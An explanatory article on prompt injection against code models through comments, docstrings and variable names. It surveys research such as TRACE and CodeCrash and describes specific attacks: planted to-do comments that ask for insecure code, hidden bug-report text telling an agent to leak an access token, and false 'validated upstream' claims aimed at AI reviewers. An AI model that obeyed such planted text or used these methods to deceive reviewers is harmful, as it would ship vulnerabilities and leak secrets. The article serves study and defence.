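# Code comments and docstrings as carriers of prompt injection against code models

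## What comments, docstrings and names are, and how they reach a model

Programmers write comments to explain lines of code, docstrings to describe functions, and names that tell colleagues what variables hold. The compiler or interpreter that translates or runs the code ignores most of this text. A code model, which is a language model used to complete, explain, review or edit code, takes it in along with the logic. Anyone who can write to a file that someone else's model will later read can therefore try to steer that model without changing what the program does. Security researchers treat such attempts as a form of prompt injection, in which text that enters a model's input as data acts as an instruction.

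Take a short Python function that returns a file some visitor has uploaded to a website:

```python
def read_upload(name):
    """Return the contents of an uploaded file."""
    # The caller has already checked that name stays inside the folder.
    path = "/srv/uploads/" + name
    return open(path).read()
```

Suppose that no caller checks anything. The comment is then false, and the function has a serious hole: a visitor who asks for a name containing "../" can climb out of the upload folder and read other files on the server. What the Python interpreter works from amounts to this:

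```python
def f(a):
    "Return the contents of an uploaded file."
    b = "/srv/uploads/" + a
    return open(b).read()
```

The interpreter discards the comment and stores the docstring as text. It keeps the names but attaches no meaning to them, so renaming them consistently everywhere would not change what the function does. A model receives the full source text, including the comment, split into tokens, the numbered chunks of text that language models take as input. The false comment is the longest line in the function, and it bears directly on the question a security reviewer would ask.

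A comment is text in a source file that the compiler or interpreter ignores. In Python it starts with a hash sign and runs to the end of the line. The one exception in the language reference, described in the Python Software Foundation's *Lexical analysis*, is that the interpreter obeys a comment on the first or second line that declares the file's character encoding. Some bug-finding programs also let a programmer silence a warning with a specially worded comment. Code-hosting sites also use the word "comment" for a remark in a discussion thread.

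A docstring is text that a programmer attaches to a function, class or module to describe it. In many languages it is just a comment in a special format, but Python makes it part of the program. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), which sets out Python's docstring conventions, defines it as a string that is the first statement of the thing it describes. Python stores this string where running code can read it. *PEP 257* also recommends that a script's docstring double as the usage message the script prints when someone runs it with the wrong arguments. A docstring can therefore change what a program displays, though it rarely changes what the program computes. Python's -OO option removes docstrings altogether (Python Software Foundation, *Command line and environment*).

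An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a variable, function, class or file. The interpreter uses it to tell one thing from another, and apart from a few rules about leading underscores, the choice of name makes no difference to it. Python sets no upper limit on an identifier's length. A variable called `path_checked_against_upload_folder` expresses much the same falsehood as the comment above, and it would remain after a tool stripped the comments out.

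### How each kind of tool builds its input

This text matters to an attacker only once a tool sends it to a model, and tools differ a lot in how much they send.

A completion tool suggests the next lines as the programmer types. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the inline suggestions of its coding assistant, Copilot, the tool sends a model a prompt containing the code around the cursor and snippets from other files open in the editor. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists the file's name and type, the project's structure and its file paths. In an earlier account, GitHub (2023) explained that software picks the snippets by comparing the open files with the code near the cursor and copying the pieces that match best. The engineers found that a very low bar for a match gave the best suggestions, and one of them, Albert Ziegler, reported that even a poor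 match was better than none. Planted text may therefore reach the model from a stranger's code open in another tab, even if the programmer is editing a different file.

Copilot also labels the code before the cursor as prefix and the code after it as suffix, so the model gets some information about where text is in the file, but not about who wrote it. A completion tool cannot simply ignore comments to block an attacker's instructions, because programmers rely on comments to steer it too. GitHub advises them to guide suggestions with comments such as "use recursion", and Microsoft counts a comment in the code as one form the user's request can take.

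A review tool reads a proposed change and reports problems. On GitHub, a contributor asks a project to accept edits by opening a pull request, which shows the added and removed lines as a diff. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's agents describes a prompt that combines the code changes with other context, such as the pull request's title and body, and any custom instructions from the project. When the contribution comes from outside the project, a stranger wrote nearly all of that except the custom instructions. Since March 2026 the reviewer has also fetched related code, directory structure and references as it needs them, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). GitHub elsewhere describes this as analysis of the entire repository, meaning all of the project's files. As a result, a false comment that a maintainer accepted months ago can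 now enter the review, even if it is in a file the new change doesn't touch.

A coding agent is a code model that can also read files, edit them and run commands. It builds most of its input as it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's Codex. Codex sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either an answer or an action to run, such as a command that prints a file. Codex runs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so a comment that the agent read at its third step is still in the input at its thirtieth, unless Codex has condensed the conversation to save space.

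A coding agent can read files that the user didn't choose. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent may then run the tests, search for the relevant source files, read them and make edits. The document contrasts this with inline assistants that use only the current file. Copilot also takes snippets from open tabs, but an agent can still reach more files, so an attacker's comment only has to be in a file that the agent's search finds.

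### One sequence, no authors

Whatever the tool collects, the model receives as a single sequence of tokens. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, write this down formally. Let D be everything the developer wrote (the request, the instructions, the developer's own code) and let U be everything from elsewhere, such as imported files, pasted snippets and the output of other tools. The model then draws its completion from

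π(· | D ∪ U),

a probability distribution over possible continuations given D and U together. The trouble is in the union sign. Once the tool has merged the two sets, the model has no dependable way to tell which text belonged to which. What is missing is provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of text and by what route it reached the model.

The formula describes a bare model, and a modern agent does somewhat better. Every item in Codex's initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), and command output comes back as a separate type of item, which a model can learn to give less authority. But the label only shows how the text reached the model, not who wrote it. A source file that thirty people have edited arrives as the output of one command. An agent with a shell could use version control to look up who last changed each line, but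 the file's text doesn't include that information.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's input, so that the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. Models have no equivalent, and the NCSC warns that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely.

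### Instructions and false claims

Planted text can do two quite different jobs. It can give an instruction, or it can make a false claim.

Some planted instructions to the model are crude. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, describe hidden text in a bug report that addressed a project's AI agent by its function, referred to a made-up maintenance mode, and told the agent to copy an access token to a place where it might leak. Other instructions would pass for a colleague's note. Most of the planted comments that Munir and colleagues tested are to-do items inside unfinished functions. They ask for the missing code in an insecure form, such as a web page that runs any operating-system command the visitor names.

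The comment in `read_upload` falsely claims that a check has taken place, but it gives the model no instruction. If the attack works, it is because the model takes the claim into account and concludes, by otherwise sensible reasoning, that the code is safe. This is a borderline case under a strict definition of prompt injection, which requires an instruction, but the attacker, the file and the route to the model are the same as for an injected instruction.

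False claims are also the harder of the two to spot. Goodger and van Rossum want a function's docstring to cover its arguments, its side effects and the restrictions on when a programmer may call it. A careful programmer ought to write sentences like "The caller must check the name first", and changing this one to "the caller has checked the name" turns a requirement into an assurance. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would not flag the new sentence, because it contains none. Often a reader can't refute the claim from the file alone either, because the supposed check is in another file or in another company's service. An honest programmer may also have written the same words years earlier, when they were true.

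Grammar doesn't help distinguish a planted instruction from documentation. Python docstrings conventionally describe a function's effect as a command, such as "Return the pathname" rather than "Returns the pathname". Ordinary source files contain many imperatives, and nearly all of them are harmless.

### Who can write the text

In these scenarios, an attacker can attempt an injection by controlling one fragment of what the model will read, without access to the model, its training data or the developer's request. Several kinds of people have that control.

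A contributor is the most obvious source of a planted comment. Anyone with an account can open a pull request on most public projects, and where the maintainers have switched on automatic review, Copilot reviews every pull request, so the comment reaches the project's model before any human has accepted the change. Someone who can commit directly to a shared repository can place text in files that colleagues' tools will pick up for as long as it stays there.

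A package author works in the other direction, publishing code that other people's programs depend on. An agent that needs to call the package may well open its source to see how. Munir and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single popular package can reach more than 100,000 dependents. Nakibly and Babo draw the same distinction on GitHub between a project's README (its introductory page), which maintainers write and visitors' agents read, and bug reports, which anyone can write and maintainers' agents read. An attack in a README thus requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's users or, one might add, someone who has taken over a maintainer's account.

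Developers also paste code from forum answers and blog posts, comments included, which puts a stranger's text in the developer's own file. Even a tool that treated every other file as untrusted would have no reason to treat this one that way.

Models can also write comments. One tool's output often becomes another's input, and a model that has read a false claim can repeat it in a new comment. GitHub's cloud agent signs its commits as Copilot and names the human who started the task as co-author, so the project's history records where the comment came from, but the next model to open the file will normally get only the text.

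Authorship matters because the words alone do not settle whether an instruction is an attack. Nakibly and Babo note that a project can configure its own agent to skip a bug report, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and remarks on GitHub and found 43 attacks. Because they looked for hidden text in threads, not comments in source files, the figure is weak evidence of how common planted comments are.

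### What the experiments count

Most experiments on planted instructions report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the planted text produced the result the attacker wanted. Each study sets its own definition of success, which can be generous or strict. Munir and colleagues count a success when the generated code contains at least one weakness that their detectors grade as medium or worse, even if it is not the weakness the comment asked for. A study of agents might count only the runs in which the agent executed one specific command. It also matters whether the attacker wrote a fixed comment in advance or kept adjusting it to the model under attack.

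The usual measure for false claims is the detection rate, the share of vulnerable or malicious samples that a reviewer flags, which the attacker wants to lower. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer that flags every file scores 100%.

A change in either rate can be expressed in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 flaws without planted comments and 60 with them, the detection rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, or by a quarter. If insecure completions rise from 1% to 5%, the rate has risen by four percentage points, or fivefold.

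## Why models read comments as the developer's intent

Tools merge everything they collect into one sequence, so a model cannot tell who wrote a comment. That does not explain why the model gives comments any weight when an interpreter discards them. Comments probably carry weight because they are useful to the model. They help it predict code, the makers of coding tools ask programmers to write them for it, and most of them are true. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and the most careful experiment on the subject suggests that models are also not very good at checking code.

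### What training teaches

A code model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it public source code. Python docstrings come at the start of a function, and Java and C programmers put the description above it, so the model reads the description before the body. After a docstring such as "Return the names in alphabetical order", code that sorts something is much more likely, so a model that uses the docstring will predict the body better than one that ignores it.

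Information theory gives the size of the advantage. Let S be the first line of a function, D its docstring and B its body. For an ideal predictor, reading the docstring saves

H(B | S) − H(B | S, D)

bits on average, where H is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to spell out the body given what the predictor already knows. The saving is positive whenever docstrings carry any information about the code under them. False docstrings in the collection make it smaller, but it would take a great many of them to bring it to zero. At no point does training on prediction check whether a docstring is true.

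In 2021, OpenAI built a benchmark around this ordering. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, each made up of a function's first line and a docstring, often with an example or two. The model writes the body, and a set of tests checks whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark with a model called Codex. Its researchers noted that Codex could write code from docstrings because code typically follows a docstring, and that writing a docstring for finished code was harder. Companies kept reporting HumanEval scores for years. A model can only do well on the benchmark by treating the docstring as the specification, and the benchmark assumes that the docstring is right.

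If this account is correct, models should act on planted comments even before they are trained to follow instructions. Munir and colleagues tested four base models, which have only learned to continue text, and six instruction-tuned models, which were also trained on requests and answers. Under attack, the base models wrote insecure code in 86.5% of cases on average and the instruction-tuned models in 84.5%, which fits the training explanation well. However, all ten were fairly small open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

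In a single case from the same work, in July 2026, a bigger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused a direct request to write code that let a visitor's input set administrator-only fields, but complied when the same request appeared as a to-do comment in an unfinished function. Munir and colleagues offer this case as an illustration and did not include it in their measurements. Their explanation is that companies train models to refuse requests for openly forbidden content, whereas insecure code looks like ordinary code and gives a model no comparable cue to refuse.

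### What the toolmakers ask for

GitHub advises programmers to steer Copilot with comments, and other tools also use comments or docstrings to guide models. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, can watch a project's files and start work when a programmer saves a comment containing a certain marker. Several agent frameworks pass a function's docstring to the model as the description of a tool it may use.

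OpenAI relies on comments in its own work too. It describes a workflow called docs-sync, in which an agent inspects recent changes to a project, lists the documentation updates it needs and asks for approval before editing. In one Python project, docs-sync treats docstrings and comments as the "source of truth" for the reference documentation. A false docstring in that project would end up in the official documentation unless the person approving the edit checked it against the code.

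This evidence shows that companies have a reason to keep models attentive to comments. A model that ignored comments would be safer against planted ones but much worse at the job programmers bought it for. The evidence doesn't show that product design made models attentive to comments, since they already were before the products existed.

### Most comments are true

Even a rational reader should pay attention to comments if most of the people who write them are honest. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers, as nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

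Suppose a reviewer looks at 1,000 samples of code, of which 300 have a security flaw. Programmers have written "validated upstream", meaning that earlier code has already checked the input, on 80% of the safe samples and 10% of the flawed ones. The comment therefore appears on 560 safe samples and 30 flawed ones, and Bayes' rule gives

P(flaw | comment) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 5%.

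The reviewer began with a 30% chance of a flaw, and the comment has rightly brought it down to about 5%.

If an attacker puts the same comment on every flawed sample, it appears on 300 flawed samples and the same 560 safe ones, so the chance that a sample with the comment is flawed is 300 / 860, or about 35%. That is slightly higher than the chance before the reviewer read the comment, so the comment should not reassure anyone. A reviewer who still trusts the old figure will expect about 44 flawed samples among the 860, when there are actually 300.

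The comment can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct finding. Suppose a reviewer, judging the code itself, flags 90% of flawed samples and 10% of safe ones, whether or not the comment is there. With honest programmers, 27 of the 83 flagged samples that carry the comment are flawed, about a third, so a busy reviewer might reasonably dismiss the flag. Under the attack, 270 of 326 are flawed, or 83%, and dismissing the flag is a serious mistake.

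Part of the problem is that attackers are too rare to change the overall odds much. If only three of the 300 flawed samples come from an attacker, the chance of a flaw behind the comment rises from 5.1% to 5.5%. Someone who learned from the whole collection would have no reason to become more suspicious, even though all three of the attacker's samples are flawed. The right estimate depends on who wrote the comment, but a model normally has no record of that and can only judge the claim by its content. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares the task of filters that screen an agent's input to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

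### TRACE: when documentation and code disagree

The example assumes that a reviewer weighs comments against its own reading of the code. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) tests how well models do that. Its approach, TRACE, uses 456 Java methods (functions) from 25 real software systems. Each method comes as four texts: the code, the signature (the method's name, inputs and output type), the opening of a test, and the Javadoc (Java's form of docstring). The study excluded methods whose inline comments might have given the models unintended hints.

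They then made six altered versions of each bundle. Three were missing part of the Javadoc. Another had a fault only in the Javadoc, and another had a fault only in the code. In the last, the Javadoc and code contradicted each other. To create the contradiction, they changed only the Javadoc in a third of cases, only the code in a third, and both in the rest. Some faults were gross, while others affected only a rare corner case. The altered code had to compile, and the changes were unmarked.

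Seven models judged every bundle: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Chat, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning. The prompt told them not to side with the Javadoc or the code by default. They had to score the quality of each text, report conflicts, rank the four texts by reliability and state their confidence. Of 22,344 attempts, 22,339 produced a usable answer. None of the models is newer than February 2026, so the exact figures are out of date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that month, and its *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship from July.

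Models flagged 67–94% of the faulty Javadocs. Part of that reflects a general tendency to report conflicts, because they also reported them in unaltered bundles, from 6% of bundles for GPT-4o to 39% for Sonnet. The detection figures in this table are net of those false alarms.

| Measure, across the seven models | Fault in the Javadoc | Fault in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Detection above the false alarm rate | 54.8–76.5 points | 14.0–42.5 points |
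| Gap in overall quality score between gross and subtle faults (scale 0 to 1) | 0.152–0.253 | 0.049–0.123 |
| Highest agreement between the fault's location and the reliability ranking | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The results for outright contradictions were similar. Models detected 50% (GPT-4o) to 91% (Sonnet) of them overall, but detection was 21 to 43 percentage points lower when only the code had changed than when both texts had. A reader who carefully compared the two texts would notice a mismatch equally well whichever one had changed.

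Weak checking of code explains the results better than blind trust in documentation. All seven models marked down faulty Javadoc, which a model that trusted it blindly would not do. Opus often noticed a contradiction but named only the Javadoc as the affected text, so the strict scoring counted a miss. An error in an English sentence often clashes with the signature or the rest of the description, but a model can find a wrong loop boundary only by working out what the loop does. If the Javadoc still reads sensibly, nothing else prompts the model to look.

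The reliability rankings fit this reading. Ulfat and colleagues scored them with Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A positive score means that the model ranked the faulty text lower. For faulty Javadocs, only Sonnet (0.33) and Opus (0.30) had meaningfully positive scores. No model scored above 0.10 for faulty code, so models often still ranked code as reliable after reporting that it clashed with its description. Six of the seven models stated about the same confidence when they missed a contradiction as when they caught one, and only DeepSeek's confidence was noticeably lower when it missed one.

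In TRACE, Ulfat and colleagues never tested models on faulty code without a Javadoc, so their results cannot show whether a reassuring description made the models less careful or the models would have missed the fault anyway. This question matters for planted comments, and CodeCrash, a benchmark that adds misleading comments and names to working programs, comes closer to testing it.

The models in TRACE did worst when only the code was wrong. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a flawed function under a docstring that describes the correct behaviour. Models may well do even worse in real reviews, since TRACE explicitly asked them to look for conflicts. However, its faults were ordinary bugs in one language, some of them written by a language model, and a security flaw may be easier or harder to spot.

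### What the laboratories have written down

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, including how to treat instructions that turn up inside files. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its central part, the chain of command, which gives each instruction a level of authority. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs had no authority by default, and a model was to treat any instruction inside them as information.

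The same passage made an exception for programming. A user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature delegates some authority without saying so. OpenAI therefore expected the assistant to act in line with README files, "relevant code comments" and AGENTS files, which hold a project's instructions for coding agents. The release notes call this implicit authority, which applies when acting on it matches what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. The assistant was to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that were clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could do serious damage. In other cases it was to make its best guess and tell the user plainly that it had done so.

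OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and published the current version on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a document reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The exception for code comments therefore probably remains in substance, though its wording may have changed.

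Two of the changes he lists are relevant to planted text. Manipulation by third parties is now a main category of risk, whereas the old version mentioned it under misaligned goals. But the rule that a model must control the side effects of its actions has moved from root level, which nobody can override, to a default that users can override. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI still concedes that its deployed models do not fully follow the Spec.

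Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, documents, search results and tool outputs count as inputs to the conversation, and Claude should treat instructions inside them as information to consider. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not obey them, but it may take their presence into account when working out what the user wants.

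On paper, both companies' rules are reasonable protection against planted instructions, and training models to respect provenance is one way to implement them. The rules do much less against false claims. The comment in `read_upload` gives no order, so a model that accepts it as information has followed the rule, and that acceptance is all the attacker needs.

### Is a comment in the user's own repository the user's word?

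Suppose a user asks an agent to add a download page to the project that contains `read_upload`, and the agent comes across the comment. There is a good case for treating the comment as something the user has told the agent, because the user chose this project and set the agent to work in it. People leave out of a request whatever the files already cover, such as a first line that reads "a script generates this file, do not edit it by hand." An agent that disregarded such comments would do the work badly or constantly interrupt the user with questions about things the files already explain. Treating comments this way is clearly right for a small project whose only programmer wrote every comment.

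Most projects contain code from colleagues, outside contributors and copied sources, and the user may never have opened the file in question. The agent may even have written the comment, because OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex includes an instruction to add comments to code. In that case, a model that reads the comment as the user's intent is relying on an earlier model's guess, which perhaps no person ever checked.

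Even explicit delegation has limits. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page that someone has since tampered with. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask before turning off two-factor authentication as the page instructs. If an explicit order to follow the page doesn't authorize that change, an unspoken assumption about comments surely doesn't either.

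OpenAI suggests trusting a text according to how much the user probably knows about it and controls it. An AGENTS file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. By this test, a comment that the user committed this morning deserves more trust than one inside a package that the project downloads automatically. On this view, a comment is evidence of what the user wants, and its strength depends on who could have written it.

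Even a comment that reflects the user's intent only settles matters the user is entitled to decide. The user can decide that `read_upload` should skip its check, and a comment can be decent evidence of that decision. But a comment saying that the caller performs the check doesn't make it true. An agent with access to the whole project should find the callers and verify that they do, whoever wrote the comment.

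When a model reviews a stranger's pull request, it no longer has reason to read a comment as the intent of the developer it is working for, because the comment's author is the person whose work it is judging. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives a similar example, in which a developer asks the model whether a reply to a blog post is spam. The reply advertises a cryptocurrency and assures any language model reading it that it is certainly not spam. OpenAI wants the model to classify it as spam.

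## Tests of code comprehension with misleading comments and names

TRACE left open whether a reassuring docstring makes a model less careful. Other researchers have approached the question differently, by taking a working program, changing only the text around its logic, such as comments and names, and asking a model what the program does. These tests involve no attacker or security flaw. The program's behaviour stays the same, so any change in the model's answers comes from the changed text.

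### CodeCrash

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models a Python function and a call to it, and asked for the exact value that the call returns. The 1,279 questions come from two older benchmarks. The 800 from CRUXEval use short functions written by a language model, all named `f`. The 479 from LiveCodeBench use 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a programming exercise site, and their functions have meaningful names such as `minimumCost`. The researchers first deleted all existing comments to get a baseline score for each model. Then they altered the programs' text and ran every altered program to confirm that it still worked.

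Here is an invented function of the same kind:

```python
def count_long(words):
    total = 0
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > 3:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The call `count_long(["tea", "milk", "bread"])` returns 2. The table shows how four of the manipulations would change this function, and how many percentage points the models lost on average when they had to answer immediately.

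| Manipulation | In the example | All questions | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False descriptive comments | A comment beside `total += 1` claims that the line has no effect | 13.5 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| The same kind of text as print statements | The program prints that claim when it runs | 13.3 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Plausible false hint | A comment beside `return total` gives the return value as 3 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
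| Neutral names | `count_long` becomes `f`, `words` becomes `Var_1` | 4.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

The models got about 57% of the clean questions right on average, so the false comments reduced their correct answers by roughly a quarter. Renaming lowered accuracy more on the LeetCode code than on CRUXEval, whose functions had no meaningful names to begin with. Print statements lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as comments did, which suggests that the English sentences misled the models, whatever form they took.

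Individual models differed a lot. On the LeetCode questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 points to false comments and 13 to false hints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to false comments and 32 to false hints.

The 13.5-point loss is not a reliable measure of how often models believe comments. A wrong answer counted as wrong whether or not it matched what the comment claimed. CodeCrash also has no condition with true or irrelevant comments, so some of the loss may come from clutter. When Lam and colleagues inserted code that never runs, scores fell by 6.5 points even though that code makes no claim. The models had to give the answer without writing anything else, and a programmer who had to name the return value at a glance would probably rely on the comments too.

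The researchers also reversed the task, giving the models an output and asking for an input that produces it. In this version, scores rose by about 4% in relative terms when the comments were false. In one case, the comments in a string-processing function claimed that most of its operations did not affect the result, so GPT-4o picked an input that would trigger none of them, and that input happened to be correct. Because false comments can lead a model to a correct answer in this way, a higher score on the reversed task is weak evidence that the model understood the code.

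### Correct working, wrong answer

In one question, the function merges three collections into a dictionary, with each element as a key. False comments in the code state that the merging step does nothing and that the function always returns an empty dictionary. Lam and colleagues report that GPT-4o worked through the steps and reached the right result, then contradicted it by accepting the claim that the merging step had no effect, although its written reasoning never mentioned any comment.

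Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar with a false hint. The function returns the length of the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers alternately rise and fall by one. For the list 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, the answer is 4. The model reached a length of 4 in its trace but then gave 3, the number in the hint, as the final value. Without the hint, it reached 4 and gave that as its answer.

Every step in these explanations is sound except the last, and nothing in the GPT-4o trace shows that the comment caused the error. The influence was visible in a third case, where Qwen2.5-72B counted the characters in a string correctly, then cited a print statement as its reason for answering with an empty list. Lam and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

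### What step-by-step reasoning changed

When the prompt told the models to execute the program step by step before answering, they got about 78% of the clean questions right. False hints then reduced accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 11.1. The loss from ordinary false comments fell much less, from 13.5 points to 11.0, and the loss from print statements rose slightly, from 13.3 points to 14.6, partly because models tended to work the printed sentences into their reasoning. Relative losses look better because the clean scores had risen, with the loss from comments falling from 24% to 15%.

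Telling a model to ignore the comments helped only if it could also reason. On the LeetCode questions with false comments, GPT-4o had to answer immediately and scored 45.7% without this instruction and 45.9% with it. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% it scored on the clean code.

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before they answer. They ran one of them, o3-mini, at low and at high effort. The results on the LeetCode questions were:

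| Model | Clean score | Loss, false comments | Loss, print statements | Loss, false hints | Average reasoning tokens, clean → false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 12.3 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

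DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always recovered from the false hint, but they used two to three times as many tokens. Unexpectedly, o3-mini gave more wrong answers after false hints when it thought for longer. One possible reason is that a comment stating the return value looks like part of an answer key, so a model that expects test questions to be accurate may decide that its own calculation is wrong. Print statements did less harm than comments to all of these models, though the differences were often only a few points. This fits the idea that the models treat comments as information about the code and printed text as just output.

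In four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B got stuck. On one of them it calculated the correct answer, −1, twice before its reasoning turned to the hint, which gave 12. It then repeatedly re-ran the calculation, looked for numbers in the input that would add up to 12, wrote that it was confused, and repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until it hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens. A false comment can therefore cost money for someone who pays by the token, even if the model never accepts the comment's claim.

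*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models would report faults in requests for code, which a model can't do when it is asked only to predict an output. The test used 1,800 faulty requests. A third contained misleading comments or hints made much as in CodeCrash, and the others lacked necessary information. Without being told to check for errors, the models reported between 12% (o4-mini) and 57% (DeepSeek-R1) of the faults. When the request told them to check, the range was 46% to 81%, and GPT-4.1 rose from 23% to 81%.

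The headline figures support at most the claim that models often write code from a faulty request without mentioning a fault they could have reported. The figures combine all three kinds of fault, so they don't give a rate for false comments, and they don't include a false alarm rate.

### Removing a true name and planting a false one

CodeCrash replaced names with neutral placeholders, which isn't what an attacker would do. The variable name `unchecked_path` is a clue that nothing has checked the path. Renaming it `var1` removes the clue, so the reader has to rely on the code, while renaming it `checked_path` supplies a false clue. If a model does worse with `var1`, it had been using the name. Only a further drop with `checked_path` shows that the model follows a name even when the code contradicts it.

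Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, separated the two effects. They prepared several versions of each function, including one with its original names, one with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and one with names taken from an unrelated function. In one test, the model saw the code and had to choose between its correct description and the description of the function that had supplied the false names.

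| Model | Original names | Neutral names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models scored almost as well when the names were removed, but 20 to 25 points lower when the names were false. They could evidently tell from the logic which description was right, yet the false names still changed some of their answers. The wrong option was always the one that the false names suggested, so an error here, unlike one in CodeCrash, shows that the model followed the names.

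The same thing happened when models had to finish a partly written function. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 89.4% of the functions correctly with neutral names, slightly more than with the original names (86.2%), but only 57.5% with false names. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the beginning of a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average. The names in it suggested counting even and odd numbers, and the model wrote code that did that instead.

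Shen and colleagues also found a limit to the effect. They asked three models to name the types (such as number or list) of 317 variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code. Replacing a variable's name with a placeholder or a false name changed scores by at most about three points in either direction, and no change from the original was statistically significant. False names seem to matter most when a question is about what the code is for and the evidence is spread over several lines.

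*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of renaming on four models: GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models' summaries of code were much worse without the original names. GPT-4o recognised one class (a bundle of related functions and data) as a Minesweeper game, but after the renaming it described updates to a grid line by line. Its score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while the other models lost 11 to 20 points. This is not clearly a failure of understanding, since the word "Minesweeper" gave information that the logic conveys only indirectly. Summaries of solutions to programming-contest problems, where most names are only one or two letters long, were barely worse after renaming.

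They then had the models predict outputs for 37 complicated classes and 96 complicated contest solutions. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct predictions was:

| Names in the code | Classes | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Neutral placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings that look alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
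| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Misleading names did much less harm than look-alike strings, which are hard to tell apart but don't misdescribe the code. On contest solutions, misleading names even did less harm than neutral placeholders. The tasks differ from those of Shen and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict these. A model calculating a value can follow the operations and treat a name as a label, but a model describing what a function is for has to sum up the operations itself, and it can use the name as a ready-made summary. False comments hurt output prediction much more than false names did, perhaps because comments can state the result.

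Some of the drop in scores in these tests may not reflect worse comprehension. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the models new inputs for the same programs and counted how often they still gave the output from the published benchmark, which was now wrong. GPT-4o did so 13 times on the contest solutions with the original names, five times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. The original names apparently helped it recall answers from training. A model that scores lower after a renaming may therefore have lost access to a memorised answer, in which case its original score overstated its comprehension.

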